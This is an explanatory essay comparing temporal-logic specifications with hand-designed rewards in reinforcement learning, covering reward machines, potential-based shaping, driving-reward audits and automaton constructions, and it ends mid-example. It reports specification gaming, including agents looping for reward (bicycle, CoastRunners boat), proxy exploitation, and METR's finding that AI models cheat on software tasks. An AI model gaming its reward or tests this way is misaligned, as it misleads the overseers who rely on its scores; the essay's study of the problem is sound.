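# Temporal-logic specifications versus hand-designed rewards in reinforcement learning: do training and evaluation objectives match?

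## Two ways to state a goal, and where training and evaluation can part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. People write the rule that determines the reward, but after training they usually judge the agent by a different measure, such as whether a robot delivered the parcel or a car got through the junction without touching anything. An agent can earn a high total reward and still do badly on that measure.

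One proposed remedy is to write the goal as a formula in temporal logic, which specifies what must happen over time and in what order. Designers generate the reward from this formula by a fixed procedure, then test the trained agent against the same formula. The question is how much this reduces the mismatch between training and evaluation, compared with a reward written and tuned by hand.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines an objective as a specification of which trajectories are desirable, where a trajectory is the sequence of states that the agent and its environment pass through. A reward function is the usual way to write such a specification, and a temporal-logic formula is another.

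### Stating the goal as a reward

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that can follow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, however the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state it assigns a probability to each action. A policy acting in an MDP produces a run, and the rewards along the run, weighted by how late they arrive, add up to its return:

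return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours collecting rewards sooner. Because actions can have random outcomes, the algorithm maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy might produce.

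*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small office as a test world, which also serves as the running example here. A robot moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee by reaching the coffee machine, delivers it by reaching the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The designers want the robot to deliver the coffee without breaking any decorations.

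Suppose the designers write the reward by hand. The obvious rule rewards only delivery, but an untrained robot moves more or less at random and may go a very long time without making one, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to learn from. So the designers add extra rewards, which practitioners call shaping: +1 for each coffee pickup and +10 for reaching the office, which ends the episode.

In this example, the discount factor is 0.99, the robot can collect a new coffee every 4 steps, the office is 6 steps from the machine, and the clock starts at the first pickup. A robot that takes its first coffee straight to the office earns 1 + 10 × 0.99⁶, or about 10.4. A robot that stays by the machine and keeps collecting earns 1 + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99⁴), or about 25.4. Collecting for a while and delivering later does not help either, because at any pickup staying is worth about 24.4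 in further reward and leaving about 9.4, so the best policy for this reward never goes to the office.

The designers can fix this with an office bonus above roughly 25.9 or a discount factor of 0.97, at which delivering earns 9.3 and looping 8.7. It is a little worrying that the discount factor can decide whether the coffee is delivered, since people often choose it to help the algorithm learn. These fixes also depend on the details of the environment. With a bonus of 30 and a machine that refills every 3 steps, looping wins again, 33.7 to 29.2. With the old machine and a robot that starts 2 steps from the office and 8 from the coffee, the best policy skips the coffee, since the robot gets the bonus for reaching the office with or without a cup. The reward also has no term for the decorations.

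Real rewards are designed in much the same way. Even expert practitioners commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a confusion between stating what the agent should accomplish and guiding it while it learns. In the office example, the +10 was meant to state the goal and the +1 to guide learning, but the algorithm added them together.

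### Stating the goal as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of events. Its basic units are propositions such as "the robot is at the office", which are true at some steps of a run and false at others. LTL combines the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") with operators for time. Two of these operators, "next" and "until", are primitive. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) derives the other two common ones from "until", with "eventually a" short for "true until a" and "always a" short for "not eventually not a".

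| Formula | Reading | True at a step if | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| X a | next a | a is true one step later | X office: the robot is at the office one step from now |
| a U b | a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that | ¬office U coffee: the robot gets coffee, and stays out of the office until then |
| F a | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step | F coffee: the robot gets coffee sooner or later |
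| G a | always a | a is true now and at every later step | G ¬decoration: the robot never steps on a decoration |

The office task is written as F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. This requires the robot to get coffee at some step, be at the office at that step or a later one, and never be on a decoration. The nested F enforces the order of events, whereas the flatter formula F coffee ∧ F office would also accept a robot that visits the office first and the coffee machine afterwards.

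A run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, with no magnitudes such as 1 or 10. A policy's score is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces makes the formula true. A robot that delivers by a clear and reliable route scores 1, and the robot that collects coffee forever scores 0.

LTL is defined over infinite runs, but robot experiments end. A variant called LTLf keeps the same syntax and applies it to finite runs. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives both sets of definitions, and LTLf adds only the condition that every step an operator refers to must lie before the end of the run. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) points out that this small change has larger consequences, especially when one temporal operator is directly inside another. For example, G F office means in LTL that the robot keeps returning to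 the office forever, but on a finite run it means only that the robot is at the office at the last step.

The choice between LTLf and LTL also affects the coffee task. In LTLf, a run that ends at the office after 6 steps has satisfied the formula. In LTL, the run continues, and the robot must avoid the decorations forever. As *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) puts it, "eventually" needs a witness at some finite time, while "always" holds unless something violates it in finite time. So no finite stretch of looping by the coffee machine proves a breach of the LTL formula, because the robot might still deliver. A tester who records a failure after watching for 200 steps is in effect using LTLf.

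Signal temporal logic (STL) can express tasks with measurements and deadlines, such as reaching the office within 60 seconds and staying at least half a metre from every decoration, because it works on real-valued signals with explicit time bounds. It also provides a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. One formula can therefore provide two evaluation measures, satisfaction probability and expected robustness. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) train for satisfaction probability and use expected robustness as an additional evaluation measure.

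A formula mentions "office", but the robot's state may be only a pair of coordinates. The labelling function connects the two by returning the set of propositions that are true at each step. In the world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, "office" is true exactly when the robot stands on the square marked as the office. On a physical robot, a camera and a classifier might assign the labels, sometimes wrongly. The logic uses only the labels, so a wrong label carries over into the reward and, if the testers use the same labels, into the test.

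To track what remains to be done as the robot moves, software converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels at each step. Four states are enough for a coffee run that ends on delivery: no coffee yet, coffee collected, done, and failed. The label "coffee" moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and "office" then moves it to "done". The label "decoration" moves it to "failed" from either of the first two states.

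A reward machine is an automaton of this sort that also outputs rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw one for this task. It gives a reward of 1 on the move from "coffee collected" to "done" and nothing on any other move, so the robot gets no reward for a second cup or for arriving at the office without coffee. A reward computed from the robot's coordinates alone can't do this, because the office has the same coordinates whether or not the robot has collected coffee. When the machine's state is added to the robot's, the reward no longer depends on earlier events, and standard algorithms apply.

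Reward machines cannot base a reward on an unbounded count of visits to a state, and Shao notes that they are less expressive than LTL for tasks that concern an infinite run. Designers can draw a reward machine by hand or translate it from LTL or another formal language. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) argues for translation. Using a reward machine does not by itself prevent a faulty reward, though where the rewards come from could make a difference. Any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can be written as a reward machine with a single state, and this includes the faulty +1/+10 reward.

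### Three kinds of mismatch

The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm maximises, usually the expected discounted return. The evaluation objective is the measure people use to judge the trained policy. In the office example, it is the probability that the policy satisfies the coffee formula. Intent is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar division for policymakers. It distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy built into the system), and the revealed specification (what the system does). Only the design specification is a written objective. A scheme for temporal-logic rewards needs two written objectives, because the training reward and the evaluation test may be written separately.

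A translation mismatch exists when the policy that is best for the training reward is not best for the formula. The coffee loop, for example, earns the highest available return but satisfies the formula with probability 0. The learning algorithm is not at fault here, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise attributes a whole family of such behaviours to misspecified tasks rather than flawed algorithms. It also identifies reward shaping, the addition of extra rewards, as a source. These can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that each extra reward is a difference between scores attached to states, so returning to the same state yields no net gain.

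With the reward that gives 1 on delivery, looping earns 0 and delivering earns 0.99⁶, about 0.94, so training no longer favours the loop. Discounting can still make training and evaluation disagree. Suppose the 6-step route crosses a slippery patch where the robot has a 5% chance of sliding into a decoration, and a 16-step detour is perfectly safe. The short route earns 0.95 × 0.99⁶, about 0.89, and the detour earns 0.99¹⁶, about 0.85. Training therefore favours the short route, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.95, over the detour, which satisfies it with probability 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues trace conflicts of this sort to discounting, which makes the reward depend on when the robot finishes, whereas "eventually" depends only on whether it does. So a reward can come from the formula and still have the wrong best policy, depending on how it is constructed.

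A specification mismatch exists when the formula or the reward would not capture the intent even if an algorithm optimised it perfectly. The +1/+10 reward also has this fault, since maximising it produces a robot that hoards coffee, so the loop belongs under both headings. But the formula has gaps too. It sets no deadline, so coffee that arrives the next morning satisfies it. Its "office" is true when the robot stands on the right square, so a robot that dropped the cup on the way counts as a success. It also leaves out people in the corridor. A designer can add a clause for each of these problems once she has thought of it, but until then a policy with a perfect score may have any of them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the performance metric it optimises. This applies to a satisfaction probability as much as to a sum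 of rewards.

A robot can also score perfectly without every clause being tested. If the specification includes the clause G(spill → F clean), "whenever the robot spills, it eventually cleans up", a robot that never spills satisfies it without cleaning anything. Its score therefore doesn't show whether it would clean up a spill. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction: the formula holds although one of its clauses was never triggered. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) observes that researchers working on temporal-logic-guided learning have mainly asked whether a method improves satisfaction, return, sample efficiency or generalisation. That is a separate question from which clauses played a part in the learned policy.

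The remaining problem is learning shortfall, where the trained policy fails to reach the optimum of its own training objective. If the robot trains with the delivery-only reward on a large floor and training stops early, it may deliver in 6 runs out of 10, although a policy exists that always delivers. The reward and the formula have the same best policy here, but training hasn't found it.

A weak algorithm can hide a flaw in the reward. Trained on the +1/+10 reward, it might reach the office early by chance, never discover the loop, and bring coffee every time. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

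In a toy office, working out the best policies on paper is enough to separate these faults. With a neural network in a physics simulator, the optimum is usually unknown, so a satisfaction rate of 60% could come from a bad translation, too little training, or both.

### The claim under test

The claim is that designers address translation mismatch when they derive the training reward from the formula they use for evaluation. A hand-designed reward is written separately from that formula, so the two can drift apart whenever someone adjusts a bonus, whereas a derived reward leaves only the formula to write. Deriving the reward doesn't necessarily eliminate translation mismatch, as the slippery route shows. How it affects specification mismatch and learning shortfall is still an open question, with arguments on both sides.

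Jothimurugan and colleagues describe logical specifications as more intuitive and more precise than traditional reward functions, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) says that rewards built from logical rules encode the intended behaviour transparently. This is believable for the coffee task. A colleague who reads the formula may well notice that it lacks a deadline, but nobody can tell from looking at a bonus of 10 that it should have been 26. Still, these are judgements about notation, and neither rests on a measurement of how often people write the formula they meant, which can be easy to get wrong even when the notation is easy to read.

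The effect on learning is also unclear. Rewarding the agent only on delivery could make the shortfall worse, because the agent would again get no feedback until then, the problem that led the designers to use shaping. But the automaton makes the stages of the task explicit, and Toro Icarte and colleagues report that algorithms that exploit this structure learn from fewer samples.

Using one formula for both training and evaluation could also hide mistakes in the formula, because both results would depend on it. With the hand-designed reward, the robot earned a return of 25.4 in training but made no deliveries in testing, a mismatch that would prompt someone to investigate. Suppose instead that the reward and the test both come from the coffee formula, which doesn't account for the robot dropping its cup. The robot could then drop the cup on every trip, deliver no coffee, and still get the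 highest possible training return and a satisfaction probability of 1. To find the mistake, someone would have to watch the robot or write a second test without looking at the first.

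## Case reports and surveys of hand-designed rewards

The coffee loop is invented, but two well-known agents went in circles for much the same reason. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage of theirs quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away.

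The other agent steered a boat in CoastRunners, a racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy.

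Comparing training with evaluation would not have exposed the fault in the boat's case. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games on the assumption that the score reflected performance in the race. The game score was therefore both the training objective and the evaluation objective, and the burning boat scored higher than the human players.

AI systems still game their scores. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

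Case reports show that such failures occur, and in these two the mechanism is clear. They can't show how often failures occur, because people write up the failures and not the many agents that behaved as expected. They also can't show whether a formula would have prevented the failure. "Eventually finish" gives the looping boat a score of 0, but it is easy to pick the right formula after seeing the loop, and OpenAI's post doesn't report training a boat on that formula. Such a boat might never have reached the finish line, because it would have earned no reward before getting there.

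### Shaping that cancels around a loop

There is a repair for loops of this kind that needs no temporal logic. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to the form of the extra rewards. In the form they recommend, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is typically higher for states closer to completing the task. The extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is then

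F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps only the two ends remain:

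total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is zero. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Shaping of this form therefore shifts every policy's expected return from a given start state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

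Klassen presents the proof through the Bellman equation. This equation sets Q(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, whose solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The same identity holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is nearly optimal without it. This matters because training often stops short of the optimum.

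Klassen's slides include a toy version of the bicycle example. Four positions lead to a goal with a reward of 100, each move that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give the same bonus for moving forward but subtract 3 for moving back, so the two steps total −2, as they did without shaping.

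In the coffee task, suppose the designers keep the +10 for reaching the office and replace the +1 for each pickup with a potential. They set Φ = 1 while the robot has coffee, and Φ = 0 before the first pickup and after the episode ends. The robot's state must record whether it has coffee, and the automaton provides this record. With γ = 0.99, the first pickup earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Every later step with the coffee earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, including steps on which the robot takes another cup, and arriving at the office earns 0 − 1 = −1 on top of the +10.

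If the robot stays by the machine forever, its discounted losses of 0.01 per step add up to 0.99 and cancel the reward for the first pickup. If it delivers, the extra rewards also sum to zero. That leaves only the base rewards, which are worth 10 × 0.99⁶, or about 9.4, for delivering and 0 for looping. Delivering is therefore better than looping for any choice of bonus or refill time.

The repair does not fix the base reward's other faults, because potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, even when that policy is not what anybody wanted. The shaping adds zero to the total reward of every route, so a robot that starts close to the office still does best to skip the coffee, and breaking a decoration still carries no penalty.

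Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping that starts with different Q-values (estimates of what each action is worth). The potential therefore changes where learning starts without changing what counts as success.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a suboptimal policy the best one, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

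### Published rewards for autonomous driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* provides the best survey evidence on hand-designed rewards. Knox and four colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose 10 for close study, wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers, and then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a problem with the reward itself, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

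| Check | What counts as a failure | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that this preserves the best policy | 13 of 19 papers use shaping and 2 more arguably do; none of the 8 shaped papers studied closely discusses a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards prefer a crash to staying parked |
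| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts too many crashes per successful trip | None of 9 requires safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained policy misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one mild one, a racing car that always keeps to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | No count |
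| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | People tune the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The second and third checks cover nine rewards because a collision appears impossible in the tenth paper's task. One of the nine is for a racing video game, and the reviewers say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

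CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving, shows how the second check works. The reward published with it adds up five terms: 1 per metre of progress along the shortest route, 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, −0.00002 times the collision damage (measured from 0 to 1), and −2 each for driving fully onto the pavement or into the other lane. The reviewers scored three imagined trips on a one-kilometre route, without discounting:

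- A car that stays parked earns 0.
- A car that arrives safely at 60 km/h earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003.
- A car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h, with total damage and fully in the other lane, earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501.

The reward therefore prefers a certain crash to leaving the car parked. Wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The third check looks for the chance of success at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose the designers raise the penalty for a total crash to w, so that the crash trip earns 501 − w. A car that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway is then exactly as good as a parked one when

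0 = 1,003p + (1 − p)(501 − w)

Designers who want to reject any car that crashes more than about once in 1,000 kilometres would set p = 0.999, which requires a w of about a million. Seven of the nine rewards have no such indifference point, because even the crash scores higher than parking. Under the stricter of the other two, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for a drunk teenager would still score higher than parking.

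A formula doesn't automatically do better on these checks. If F destination ∧ G ¬crash ("eventually arrive and never crash") is scored by satisfaction probability, the parked car and the crashed car both score 0. A car that arrives once in 1,000 trips and crashes on the other 999 scores 0.001, which is higher than the parked car's score, so maximising this probability allows more risk than either of the two rewards that passed the second check. The designers could require "never crash" to hold with a probability of at least, for example, 0.9999, and then maximise the chance of arriving within that limit. But they would still have to choose the limit, just as they have to choose w.

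The review also doesn't show that these rewards made cars crash. A car able to complete the CARLA route earns 1,003 for completing it, twice what it earns by crashing. The wrong preference matters when the car can't yet drive well or the road is dangerous, because the reward then favours going ahead anyway. It is hard to tell from the published results how often this happened. In most of the eight papers with shaped rewards, the researchers compared trained policies by measures other than return, and only three papers reported return at all. When such a car collides often, a reader can't tell whether the reward was bad or the car hadn't learned well enough.

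Trial and error may explain why the reviewers found no blatant loopholes. All eight teams that described their process had started from a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms until the agent behaved satisfactorily. If a car had driven in circles, they would have changed the reward again. But a reward tuned this way risks suiting only the algorithm, training length and test scenes the designers used, a kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues later studied in experts.

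Checking rewards in advance is still difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks. It considers some of them impractical in complex traffic, where nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* quantifies the preference check with a coefficient that measures how closely a reward's ordering of trajectories matches a person's.

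### Experiments with a known gap

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately misspecified rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of a city's COVID response, a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they fixed a "true" reward and wrote one or more proxies for it, nine in all. They evaluated the agents trained on each proxy against the true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

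Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true reward depended on commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped it on the slip road, where it could not slow the others. This raised the average speed but kept the passengers in the stopped car from making any progress.

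Whether a proxy lowered the true reward seems to have depended on the kind of error in it, though nine cases are few. Pan and colleagues call a proxy misweighted if it has the right terms with the wrong weights. One of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four that measured the goal by different quantities. The ninth proxy, which measured speed only near the merge, also lowered it. If the pattern holds, adjusting weights, which is a large part of what designers do by trial and error, may not fix the more harmful kind of mistake.

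Longer training could also expose the problem. In Riverraid, one misweighted proxy did no harm as networks grew, but as training continued, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, so a test early in training would have given a misleadingly good result. Over 30 runs per policy, proxy and true reward usually had a clear positive correlation, even where the agent exploited the difference between them. The correlation was weaker for the trained policy than for one from the first 1% of training.

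Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers chose the errors, so five out of nine is not a failure rate for rewards in general. Their true rewards are also hand-written formulas for someone's goal. In the diabetes task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. The agents with larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which raised the total cost. This counts as misalignment only for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

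Theoretical work suggests that some gap of this kind is almost unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The four harmless proxies are consistent with this theorem, which guarantees that a harmful change of policy exists but not that training will make it.

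*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds a simple model of how optimisation widens the gap. The model concerns rewards learned from people's preferences, but the arithmetic is the same for hand-written rewards. The proxy reward is r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the quality that people care about, s is a feature that earns reward without contributing to quality, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the proxy is aligned. With α = 0.5, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets 0.55, while one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.75. An optimiser picks the second even if q and r rise together across most of the outputs examined beforehand.

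Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment in which the gap between proxy and true reward can be counted exactly. A cleaning robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded robot that only covered dirt reached nearly the same final sensor count as one that carried dirt to the bin (24.0 versus 23.9), but it made no deliveries, while the other averaged 3.6.

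Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. The agent ended with a sensor count of 23 and no deliveries, having covered two patches. The shaping worked in a way consistent with the theorem, but it did not correct the fault, which was in the base reward.

The gap has an exact size because every unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends in one of three ways. The robot has covered it, delivered it, or picked it up and still holds it at the end of the episode. All three raise the sensor count by 1, but only delivery raises the true reward. If "cost" is the number of covered patches plus any unit still in the robot's hands, then over an episode

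gain in sensor count = deliveries + cost

Limiting the cost to K would therefore guarantee that the number of deliveries is at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a hard limit. This agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, and the final sensor count was again 23.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents trained on a single layout, and Osei reports no runs with different random seeds. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The second agent's reported cost is 1 although it covered nothing, so by Osei's definition it finished still holding a unit of dirt, yet the paper describes its policy as free of abandoned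 dirt. The first agent's reported gain of 2 doesn't match a final count of 23, since the grid starts with 20 clean squares.

The penalty also required Osei to know both tricks beforehand, and defining a formula's labels would require similar knowledge. "Eventually every square is clean" rules out the rug trick only if "clean" means that the dirt is in the bin. If the labelling function uses the cheap sensor to determine whether a square is clean, a robot that covers all four patches satisfies the formula with probability 1.

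## Proofs that a reward can share a formula's best policy

A reward derived directly from a formula can still have the wrong best policy, as the slippery route in the office showed. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a one-line construction that prevents this for tasks with a fixed time limit. The robot runs for a fixed number of steps, H, and then gets a reward of 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 if it didn't. Every reward arrives at the same step, so discounting shrinks them all equally. The expected return is therefore the satisfaction probability times a constant, and the reward and the formula have the same best policy. With H = 20, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.78, and the safe detour is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The drawback is that the robot gets no feedback before the last step.

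Many tasks have no last step, though, such as patrolling two rooms for as long as a robot operates. Most of the proofs concern such tasks. They show that a derived reward can have the same best policy as the formula, but usually only with a suitable discount factor, which depends on facts about the environment that the designers may not know.

### From formula to reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that most methods follow. Software translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and attaches rewards to the combined model. A standard algorithm then learns from those rewards.

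The four-state coffee automaton stopped at "done", but an endless run never finishes, so it needs a different test of success. A Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting and accepts a run that visits them infinitely often. For example, the formula G F office ∧ G ¬decoration requires the robot to keep returning to the office and never break a decoration. Its automaton needs only three states: "on the way", "at the office" (accepting) and "failed" (no exit). A run visits "at the office" infinitely often exactly when the robot keeps returning there and never breaks a decoration.

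Other formulas are harder to track. F G office means that from some step on, the robot stays at the office forever. An automaton that reads one label at a time can't determine whether the current stay is the final one. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this by adding a move that reads no label. After this move, each label leads to exactly one next state, and for this formula, leaving the office leads to "failed". The agent treats the move as an extra action, and by choosing it, in effect guesses that the final stay has begun. A wrong guess makes the run fail, but Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can guess again in the next episode.

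Not every automaton of this kind is usable, because the agent must guess without seeing the future. Researchers call an automaton "good-for-MDP" if having to guess this way never lowers the best achievable satisfaction probability. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses such automata to state objectives for continuing tasks.

Each state of the combined model, called the product, pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. When the agent acts, the environment's probabilities determine the next environment state, and the label determines the next automaton state. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' tests, a grid of 20 squares and an automaton with 4 states give a product with 80 states. In another, a robot has to check on a baby, return to its charger, and fetch an adult if the baby wakes. That formula needs 47 automaton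 states, so the product has 940. The software doesn't have to build the whole product beforehand, because it can update the automaton as the environment runs.

In the product, satisfying the formula means visiting accepting states infinitely often. A policy that depends only on the current product state can achieve the best satisfaction probability, because the automaton's state serves as its memory. Under such a policy, a run in a finite product eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves and whose members it all visits infinitely often. The satisfaction probability is therefore the probability that this set contains an accepting state.

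The choice of automaton can still prevent a deterministic policy from satisfying the formula. Some automata have several accepting sets, and the run must keep visiting all of them. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, give an example in which a robot on a middle square must keep visiting the squares on both sides. The product state in the middle is the same before every trip, so a deterministic policy goes to the same side each time and never satisfies the formula. A policy that chooses at random would satisfy it, but several common deep-learning algorithms rely on deterministic policies. Cai and colleagues solve this by adding a record of which sets the robot has yet to visit in the current round.

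### Early rewards with the wrong best policy

The natural next step is to reward accepting states. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) does this with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which needs no guesses but has a more complicated acceptance condition. The automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, each made up of a good set and a bad set. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, with a positive reward for the good set and a negative one for the bad set. The paper claims to prove that this method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever such a policy exists.

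*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples. One is a 2 × 2 grid where a robot starts in a corner. The robot can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other square in its row with probability p and to the other square in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is [(F G g₀) ∨ (F G g₁)] ∧ G ¬b, where g₀ and g₁ label the two squares next to the start and b labels the opposite corner. The robot must therefore eventually stay forever on one of the two neighbouring squares and never enter the opposite corner. It can do this by going once and then resting.

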